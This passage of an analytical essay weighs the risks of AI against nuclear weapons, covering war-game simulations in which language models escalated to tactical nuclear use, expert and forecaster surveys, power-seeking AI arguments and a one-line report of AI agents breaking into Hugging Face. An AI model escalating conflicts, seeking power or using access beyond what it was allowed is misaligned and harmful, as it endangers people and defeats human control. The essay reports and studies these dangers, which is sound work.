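Disagreement about the risk itself bears most directly on the claim that AI is more dangerous. After Hiroshima, no government doubted what an atomic bomb could do. No comparable event has shown what AI could do, and in September the American president called its worst danger a hoax. Scientists dispute how high the soot from burning cities would rise, but everyone accepts that nuclear weapons destroy cities. Experts still disagree about whether a disaster caused by a superintelligence could happen at all. This disagreement makes the danger much harder to estimate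 but doesn't make it smaller.

Those who favour the analogy often answer with a story from 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recount that Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. They think AI is at a similar stage. The story shows that an eminent sceptic can be badly wrong. But people remember it because the alarm came true, and they seldom retell alarms that didn't, such as the fear, popular around 2000, that self-copying nanomachines would consume the planet.

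#### Hatz's defence of the analogy

Hatz accepts nearly all of these differences but argues that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. She sees three uses. First, nuclear strategy supplies a vocabulary for thinking about rivals who could destroy each other. Second, its failures show what not to try. Hatz also counts as a lesson the conclusion of many researchers that a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work for AI. Third, equally bold plans for AI are easier to discuss because serious people once proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

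Hatz's reply is right, but it proves less than it seems to. If a nuclear policy works for AI, the analogy was useful, and if it doesn't, the analogy was useful as a warning. Almost any comparison would pass that test. A harder test would be whether nuclear history is more useful than aviation, medicine or finance, which many of the same researchers also draw on. Her selection of works also favours her conclusion, because she left out those that discussed the analogy without recommending anything for AI.

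More importantly, her defence of the analogy concerns how to make policy. Somebody can learn a great deal from the Baruch Plan and still think that AI is far less dangerous than the bomb. The analogy's success or failure as a guide to policy is therefore not evidence of which is more dangerous.

### AI also does good

Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to bring medical breakthroughs and economic growth, and they note that nuclear technology also provided a new source of energy. The one benefit claimed for nuclear weapons themselves is that they may have kept the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting each other directly. Nobody can measure that effect, because there is no Cold War without nuclear weapons to compare it with.

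Researchers can measure some of AI's benefits. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill within days, and early treatment saves lives. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Roy Adams and colleagues, 2022) followed five American hospitals that used software to scan patients' records and warn staff of likely sepsis. When a clinician confirmed the warning within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, or about one death fewer for every 30 patients, after the researchers allowed for how ill people were. The study did not randomly assign patients to quick or slow responses, so part of the gap may come from better care in general, but even half of it would be a large benefit.

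Benefits like this one make a strong case against giving up AI altogether. If AI and nuclear weapons were equally dangerous, abolishing the weapons would deprive the world only of whatever peace they keep, while abolishing AI would deprive it of the sepsis software and thousands of other useful programs.

These benefits are a much weaker reply to Coxon or Sanders, because the sepsis software is a different kind of system from the ones they fear. It can't plan, write code or copy itself, and a country could keep it while banning anyone from building a superintelligence. Benefits count against these warnings only if the most advanced systems can provide them and safer systems can't.

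*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes that argument but sets it out fairly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of thinking. If it did what its makers intended, it could cure diseases and make societies much richer, and people would rather have those benefits sooner. On this argument, each year of delay means deaths that AGI could have prevented.

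Suppose that AGI would save 10 million lives a year, an invented but generous figure, and that a more careful approach would delay it by five years. The delay would lead to 50 million deaths that AGI would have prevented. With 8.3 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will probably think that five years of safety work could achieve that, but somebody who puts it at 0.1% can't, because the required cut is larger than the whole risk. Large benefits matter to what governments should do, but they don't settle how dangerous AI is, and people who disagree about the danger will weigh the same benefits and reach opposite conclusions.

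### Harm that builds up slowly

*Today's AI Threat*, published in 2024 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and on the website of CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, suggests that nuclear winter is a better model for the dangers of AI than the explosion people usually imagine. Most of the harm in a nuclear winter comes from disruption spreading through the climate and food supply. The paper objects to the 2023 Statement on AI Risk for pairing AI with nuclear war. It says this pairing goes back to the early Cold War, when people thought of nuclear danger as all or nothing, and ignores what scientists learned later. Its examples of spreading disruption from AI are already familiar, such as false information that breeds distrust, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic images and text that weaken democratic debate.

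The article is right that a technology can do great damage without a single moment of disaster. But nuclear winter is an odd choice for someone who wants to make the comparison less alarming. In every war that Xia's team modelled, the famine threatened far more people than the weapons killed, so AI that resembled nuclear winter would be worse than AI that resembled the explosions. Scientists can also simulate the known chain of causes that leads to the famine, while nobody has a comparable model of how false information would lead to mass death.

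*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions, none of them an existential threat on its own, weaken the systems a society relies on until a further shock causes a collapse from which the society cannot recover.

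She illustrates this with an imagined 2040. People can no longer tell real recordings from fake ones. Criminals use household devices to attack power and communication networks. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer believe any official source can't agree on what has happened. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

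Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it gives little reason to think the collapse would last. The world recovered from Covid fairly quickly, partly because connected countries could share vaccines and money. A collapse would have to be permanent to be existential, and this is the part of her argument with the least support.

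Her example also depends on more than accumulation. She writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a society that had become fragile enough, but the disturbance in her story is a simultaneous attack on three continents, which would be catastrophic even in a healthy world. Much of the killing would then come from war. The basic idea is still plausible, because a society that trusts its institutions would cope better with the same blackout.

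If Kasirzadeh is right, the usual ways of ranking AI against nuclear weapons miss part of AI's danger. An estimate of the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity within five years leaves out a decline that takes thirty years. Historians would also record the deaths in her scenario as deaths from war, hunger or unrest rather than from AI. The same is partly true of nuclear weapons, whose danger has grown and shrunk with slow changes in arsenals, treaties and trust between governments.

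Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks need central control like that used for nuclear nonproliferation, with international monitoring of the most advanced projects. But for accumulative risks she wants many separate bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Inspections that count chips would not address the accumulative scenario she describes for 2040.

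### AI may make nuclear war more likely

AI and nuclear weapons may not be separate dangers, which makes them harder to rank. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that existing kinds of AI can raise the chance of other catastrophes without being able to cause one themselves. They compare this with a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but would make the use of nuclear or biological weapons more likely.

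AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on weapons that would survive a first strike. Submarines are important because they are very hard to find. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals where the submarines are, and suggest that AI might also locate mobile launchers on land. A country that could destroy all of its rival's weapons at once might be tempted to try, and the rival might fire early rather than lose them. Hendrycks and colleagues present these as possibilities and do not show that any of them will work, but a government could start to worry before it was sure that its submarines were visible.

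A second route starts from the race to build AI. If leaders believe that the first country to reach AGI will dominate all the others, they have a reason to attack before a rival gets there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count such a preventive war among five separate catastrophic risks from AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace instead, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. They argue that any state seeking AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its project, with anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on its data centres, and that this deters states from trying. To make the plan safer, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance which actions would provoke which responses and to build data centres far from cities.

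The plan's weakness is that a rival's progress towards AGI is much harder to detect than a nuclear launch. A government might strike too early on bad intelligence, and its target might have nuclear weapons. Even someone who thinks talk of superintelligence is nonsense has reason to worry about this, because leaders only have to believe in AGI for the danger to exist.

#### The King's College simulations

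Much of the public alarm about AI and nuclear war comes from an experiment that Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published in February 2026 as *AI Arms and Influence*. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 games in all.

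On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 options ran from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number but showed the models only a description in words. To imitate the confusion of war, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

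In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side crossed the line that Payne calls tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller nuclear weapons on the battlefield. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In 76% of games, at least one side reached the level of threatening a full-scale nuclear attack. No model picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

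The table shows how often each model crossed each line, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Line crossed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts (125 or higher) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use (450 or higher) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of full-scale attack (850 or higher) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

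News outlets reported the result differently, and the paper can confuse readers because it contains the figure of 95% twice. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to threats, as both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* applies it to the use of tactical weapons. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports tactical use in about 75% of games and threats of full-scale attack in about half. Those figures are close to the averages across the three models in the table, 76% and 43%, so they are probably percentages of players, not games.

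Even the figure for use is less reliable than it looks. "Tactical use" covers everything numbered 450 or higher, including the threat at 850, which doesn't require a model to fire anything. When Claude chose that threat in one game, it described it as "staying below actual nuclear use". Models may also have crossed the threshold by accident in some games. They reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times the program had raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level.

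The rules also favoured escalation, so a model that escalated was partly just playing well. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost every one it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it crossed the tactical line every time and won 75% of those it played against other models.

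Other researchers have had mixed results. Fujimoto and Benz report that Rivera and colleagues tested five older models in 2024 and that all of them tended to escalate, though violent and nuclear actions were rare. A team writing in War on the Rocks also expected escalation, but its models found ways out of the crisis in the first round and again in the second, after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used the weapons only in a third round, when the team told the side that had them to settle the dispute on its own terms.

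That experiment suggests that much depends on the instructions. This is only partly reassuring, because a general who uses AI to plan a war will presumably tell it to win. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show that models are readier than people to use nuclear weapons in the same game, but it is good evidence that these three models had no firm rule against using them. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". He admits that his sample was small, and developers were already replacing the models.

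#### Singer's objection

Panda and Reddie note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that such experiments have produced alarming headlines. Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, thinks they have drawn the attention of researchers and officials to the wrong danger. He argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that no government is likely to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

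Singer's main reason is political. Elected leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives, and the public would not forgive them if they did. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power, and in China only one man can order a launch. Singer adds that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 to keep the decision in human hands, and that an American defence law calls for the same. Armies also have little use for AI in nuclear decisions, because planners usually choose nuclear targets in advance. They need AI to find moving targets in a fast conventional war. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for help with nuclear decisions.

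Singer thinks that AI is more likely to lead people into nuclear war in three other ways:

- Arms racing. China deters the United States with about 16% as many warheads, but Singer doubts that any leader would accept having 16% of a rival's AI. Each side's spending therefore frightens the other more than an ordinary arms race would.
- Miscalculation. Faked images have already misled heads of state, and nobody can count a rival's AI capability as they can count its ships. Leaders may also trust new weapons too much, as generals did before the First World War.
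- Speed. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and decide what to do. Hypersonic glide weapons, which steer around radar and defences, could cut that to under ten.

Speed is the weakest of these arguments against AI. Engineers were testing gliding warheads decades before modern AI, so these weapons would shorten the warning time even without it, although Singer says that AI helps to guide them. His point about racing is stronger and fits the fear of preventive war.

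Singer is probably right that no leader will hand over the launch decision. But AI could influence the decision without making it. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American programme, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, that uses AI to sort and analyse information for commanders. One of its aims is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same system. A president with eight minutes to decide will rely on whatever summary arrives. An officer who sees only a confidently worded summary may never learn the kind of detail that made Stanislav Petrov doubt the 1983 alarm.

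Payne does not disagree with Singer about the launch decision. He writes that "no one proposes" giving it to language models, and he expects AI to help with choosing targets, judging how far a crisis has escalated and communicating with the enemy. In those jobs, an AI that readily treats nuclear weapons as just another option could do harm even though a person gives the order.

This makes the two dangers hard to separate when counting expected deaths. If the largest war in Xia's table had a 1% chance of happening each year, it would account for about 57 million expected deaths a year, including those from famine. If AI raised that chance to 1.2%, it would add about 11 million. Those extra deaths would require both AI and nuclear weapons, so attributing them in full to each would count them twice, and there is no neutral way to divide them. AI could also lower the risk, for example by recognising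 sunlight on clouds, which caused the false alarm in 1983. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

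## What do experts' estimates say about which is worse?

Researchers can ask informed people how likely AI and nuclear weapons each are to cause a disaster, though nobody can neatly divide the deaths from an AI-assisted nuclear war between the two. Few studies have compared them on the same scale, and the most quoted of those did not ask about likelihood.

### The 36% headline

In April 2023, headlines reported that 36% of AI experts feared a "nuclear-level catastrophe". Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, had just reprinted the figure from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues. That paper surveyed specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, so its results are dated.

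The 327 respondents were about 5% of the people who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main outlets in the previous three years. Michael's team asked whether they agreed that it was "plausible" that an AI system's decisions could lead this century to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The form had no neutral answer, and the instructions told people with even a slight leaning to pick a side. Of those who picked a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed.

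The headlines changed nearly every part of that statement. "Plausible" became "fear", although a person can call an event plausible and put its chance at 1%. An all-out nuclear war became "nuclear-level", which might mean one bomb on one city. Specialists in one branch of AI became AI experts in general, and "this century" disappeared. Journalists were not solely to blame, because Michael and colleagues had given the item the short title "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", though respondents saw only the full statement.

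The 36% may understate the concern, because some respondents said they would have agreed with a milder comparison than all-out nuclear war. Others objected that AI systems do not make decisions, since people choose the data, the design and the use. The survey is decent evidence that about a third of one field thought AI's worst case could be as bad as all-out nuclear war, but it doesn't measure which disaster is more likely.

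### Forecasters who rated both

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, put that question directly in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on questions about the next year or two, and 80 experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Questions about 2100 can't be settled in time to award prizes, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded people who best predicted the other participants' answers.

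The institute used the usual 10% threshold for a catastrophe and counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. The table gives each group's median estimate for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | From AI | From nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% |
| Catastrophe, according to specialists | 12% | 8% |
| Extinction, according to superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% |
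| Extinction, according to specialists | 3% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause human extinction. Specialists gave AI the higher probability for both outcomes, but about 30 AI specialists judged AI while 13 nuclear specialists judged nuclear weapons. People who study a danger for a living may rate it higher than others would, so the gap between 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear weapons is weak evidence that AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

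The superforecasters' rows are a better comparison, because 88 of them answered each question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons. Some people are gloomier than others, and much of that difference cancels out when the same person rates both dangers.

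The forecasters' written reasons help explain why the order flips. Many thought a nuclear war was unlikely to kill even a tenth of humanity without either hundreds of weapons hitting cities or a severe nuclear winter, and they disagreed sharply about nuclear winter. As reasons to doubt extinction, they added that most targets would be in the Northern Hemisphere and that people live in places such as the Arctic tundra and remote Pacific islands. Some also argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down isolated communities. Others replied that an AI might compete with humans for the resources they live on, in which case living somewhere remote would not protect them.

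The ranking also depends on how far ahead the forecasts look. In 2022, superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was fifty times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030 (0.5% against 0.01%), but only about 2.5 times as likely by 2050 (1.83% against 0.73%). Specialists also thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely by 2030, but they put AI ahead by 2050.

The superforecasters' estimate of 4% by 2100 works out at about 0.05% a year, a twentieth of the 1% a year often quoted for full-scale nuclear war. Part of the difference is that their estimate excludes full-scale wars that kill less than a tenth of humanity.

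#### How the forecasts have aged

The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

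That is a reason to think the superforecasters' AI figures were too low, since their forecasts of risk relied on their forecasts of progress. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports a follow-up in which 78 of them assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Specialists' estimates rose from 2% to 6%.

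But underestimating AI's test scores doesn't prove that someone underestimated its danger. Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and the institute found no relation between a person's accuracy so far and their view of long-run risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasion, did not materially change either side's views.

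### Ord and the older estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He counted permanent collapse as well as extinction, and warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure were three times too high and the nuclear figure three times too low, the risk from AI would still be about eleven times as large. An informal poll at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes gave a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI and 1% from nuclear wars.

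Ord, the conference audience, the superforecasters and the specialists all rated AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, by margins ranging from five to one to a hundred to one. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who are already worried about AI are more likely to write books about extinction or attend conferences on it. Readers of the tournament's announcement noted that 42% of its experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has long treated AI as a priority. Only 9% of the superforecasters had. The superforecasters' five-to-one ratio is therefore the most useful of these figures, though it is four years old.

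### Surveys and forecasts since ChatGPT

In late 2023, in the largest survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at leading AI conferences how likely they thought future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered that question, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. According to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and from 0% to 70% when the highest and lowest 5% were excluded.

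The question had no deadline, so 5% could mean 5% by 2040 or 5% ever. It also combined extinction with a loss of power that everybody might survive. Grace's team did not ask about nuclear war, so comparing the 5% with the 1% a year for nuclear war does not show that nuclear war is more likely. Another much-quoted number comes from a separate survey question about what would follow if machines outperformed people at every task. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

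Estimates depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put nearly the same question to their audience beforehand, the average answer was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample of any wider group.

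The prominent individuals who give estimates are also self-selected. Yoshua Bengio said 20% in 2023, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said 10–25%. In September 2026, after Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, other researchers offered higher figures. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not agree to slow down. These figures can't be meaningfully ranked because they cover different periods and conditions, and in some cases different outcomes.

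#### Two expert panels, two meanings of "catastrophe"

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and revise their answers over several rounds. The experts thought that if organisations carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks would have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

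These numbers sound far worse than the tournament's, but "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, while the smallest nuclear war in Xia's study would kill 27 million people, not counting deaths from famine. Comparing the 21.5% with an estimate for nuclear war would therefore mean comparing events of very different sizes.

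The Forecasting Research Institute kept the higher threshold in its newest survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median AI expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

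| Chance that AI kills over 10% of people | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute did not ask separately about nuclear war, but it did ask about a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI. That leaves a third for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else, so that expert must consider AI a larger danger than nuclear war, unless a nuclear war set off by AI counts as both. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%, so nuclear war could be the larger risk.

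This is the best recent evidence on the ranking, which depends on how fast AI is expected to progress. An expert who expects rapid progress has good reason to put AI first, but one who expects AI to stall may not. The panel also answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and before METR published its measurements of faster progress in November. Both would probably raise the panel's estimates.

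In a smaller survey from October 2026, the technology site Cybernews also asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% called it very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half of the respondents expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. The two answers are compatible, because a person can expect a good outcome and still find a major risk plausible.

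#### What the public says

Polls of the public are a poor guide to which danger is greater, but they show how loosely people use words such as "likely". In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), American adults could pick up to three most likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war, more than chose climate change or a pandemic. In another YouGov poll, 46% thought the United States would probably get into a nuclear war within ten years. By contrast, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of any nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2030 at 4%.

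A Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, taken from 13 to 15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's resignation posts, found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (Blaze Media, *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026). In a poll of about 3,000 voters that summer, Jain found that 27% thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Someone who really thought extinction more likely than not would presumably rank AI above everyday issues such as petrol prices, so many of those respondents probably meant something weaker.

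### From probabilities to expected deaths

AI can be less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a disaster and still have a higher expected death toll. How much less likely it can be depends on what one assumes about nuclear war.

If a nuclear war that would kill 2 billion people has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one such war in ten years is 9.6%. Counting only the first war, that is about 191 million expected deaths. An AI catastrophe that would kill all 8.3 billion people alive would cause more expected deaths if its probability over the same ten years were above 2.3%.

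Someone who doubts nuclear winter and trusts deterrence might put the chance of nuclear war at 0.1% a year and the deaths at 100 million. That comes to about 1 million expected deaths over ten years. A chance of only 0.012% that AI kills everyone in the same decade would give the same number.

Hubinger's 10% is far above both thresholds. An estimate of 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, is just below the lower one. Many estimates fall between the two thresholds. If spread evenly over the years, the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 would come to about 0.05% per decade, and the AI specialists' 3% to about 0.4%. For someone who accepts either figure, which is worse depends on whether the soot from burning cities rises and how often leaders come close to launching.

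The gap between the thresholds is nearly 200 to one, about as wide as the best-documented disagreement about AI. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI work together to find what would change their minds. Afterwards, the worried group still gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group 0.12%. The expected deaths from nuclear war are about as uncertain as the chance of an AI catastrophe, though people tend to treat the nuclear side as known and the AI side as speculation.

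The superforecasters' figures allow a more direct comparison, because they cover both catastrophe and extinction for each danger. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed exactly a tenth of humanity, the minimum to count as one, expected deaths by 2100 would be about 46 million from AI and 39 million from nuclear weapons. If such catastrophes killed a quarter of humanity instead, the figures would be 68 million for AI and 88 million for nuclear weapons. The two are equal when the average toll is about 14%. This estimate is rough, since it combines medians from separate questions and ignores smaller disasters, but it suggests that in 2022 superforecasters saw the two dangers as about equal. On the specialists' figures, AI's expected deaths are higher whatever the toll.

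The ten-year thresholds assume that an AI disaster kills everyone. Many p(doom) figures also include terrible outcomes that most people survive, which add little to expected deaths. Comparing the 5% from the 2023 survey with the thresholds would therefore overstate AI's expected deaths.

### Why extinction may count for more than its death toll

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

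His reason was that the surviving 1% could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for hundreds of millions more, so nearly all of human history may still be to come. Extinction would end that history and prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born, while a war that killed 99% would only interrupt it. If Parfit is right, expected deaths are the wrong measure, and the 0.38% and 0.074% for extinction matter far more than the 2.13% and 4% for catastrophe. AI would then clearly be the greater danger, even on the superforecasters' numbers.

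Many people reject the premise because they hold that an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that a person who is never born loses nothing. The philosopher Jan Narveson said in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, extinction is only as bad as the deaths and grief of people who already exist. But the view also implies that a policy that wrecked the planet over two centuries would not make the people living in the ruins worse off. The policy would have changed who met whom and so who was born, and without it those people would not have existed. Most people still think such a policy is wrong, which suggests that future people count for something even when nobody can say who they will be.

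Another objection is that, even if future people count, there may not be so many of them. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that if humanity faces a high risk of extinction this century and the risk stays high, its future is probably short. Ord put the total existential risk over a hundred years at 1 in 6. If that never fell, humanity could expect about six more centuries, in which roughly 80 billion people would be born at the present rate. Losing that many people, about ten times the number alive now, would be a very large loss, but far smaller than losing everyone who might be born over hundreds of millions of years.

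Counting those 80 billion lives among the losses from extinction lowers the ten-year thresholds to about 0.2% and 0.001%. An estimate of 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, is now well above the lower threshold but still below the higher one. Ord expects the risk to fall once humanity learns to manage its technology. In that case the future is much longer, and almost any probability of extinction matters more than a war that leaves survivors. But an argument that makes tiny probabilities decisive can justify nearly anything, so there is still the question of how small a risk governments should act on.

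### Are the probabilities only guesses?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating p(doom), and that each figure reflects one person's judgement about timing, technical difficulty and politics. In Hadshar's comparison, published estimates of the probability of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI over roughly a century run from 0.0005% to 10%, so the highest is 20,000 times the lowest.

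The format of the question can also change the answer. In a survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" may write 1% on a percentage scale but 1 in 10 million when offered odds. When a reader of the tournament's announcement raised this finding, an employee of the institute replied that specialists and superforecasters are probably less affected, because they have thought about the subject or are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but the institute had not tested it on them.

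Agreement between estimates can also mislead. In November 2026, Kauk put the 2023 survey's question to 241 AI language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers'. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasts. The 241 answers are therefore closer to one estimate than to 241 independent ones. People in AI companies also read and talk to each other, so the popularity of "about 10%" among them may have a similar cause.

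One reply is that others can inspect the reasons behind some estimates. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the danger by 2070 into steps, and Hadshar lists the first four. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it would become possible to build AI systems that plan and act with advanced abilities, and an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40% chance that systems that don't seek power would be much harder to build than ones that do, and a 65% chance that some systems would then seek power in ways that do enormous damage. Each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying them gives about 14%. After including the chance that humanity would permanently lose control, Carlsmith arrived at 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022.

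His method lets a critic say which step is wrong, but it doesn't make the total precise. If each of the four figures were 15 points lower, the total would fall from 14% to 4%, and if each were 15 points higher, it would rise to 33%. Nobody can defend 65% over 50% with much confidence, so a careful p(doom) could still be several times too high or too low.

People who refuse to estimate the risks still act on a guess about them. A minister who spends a billion on nuclear safety and nothing on AI has acted as though AI's risk were small, and so has a voter who dismisses that risk as science fiction. Nuclear policy has always rested on such judgements, because there have been too few nuclear wars to calculate how often they happen. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, argued in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential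 risks* that published probabilities at least give people in policy debates a place to start, so that they can say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters and why.

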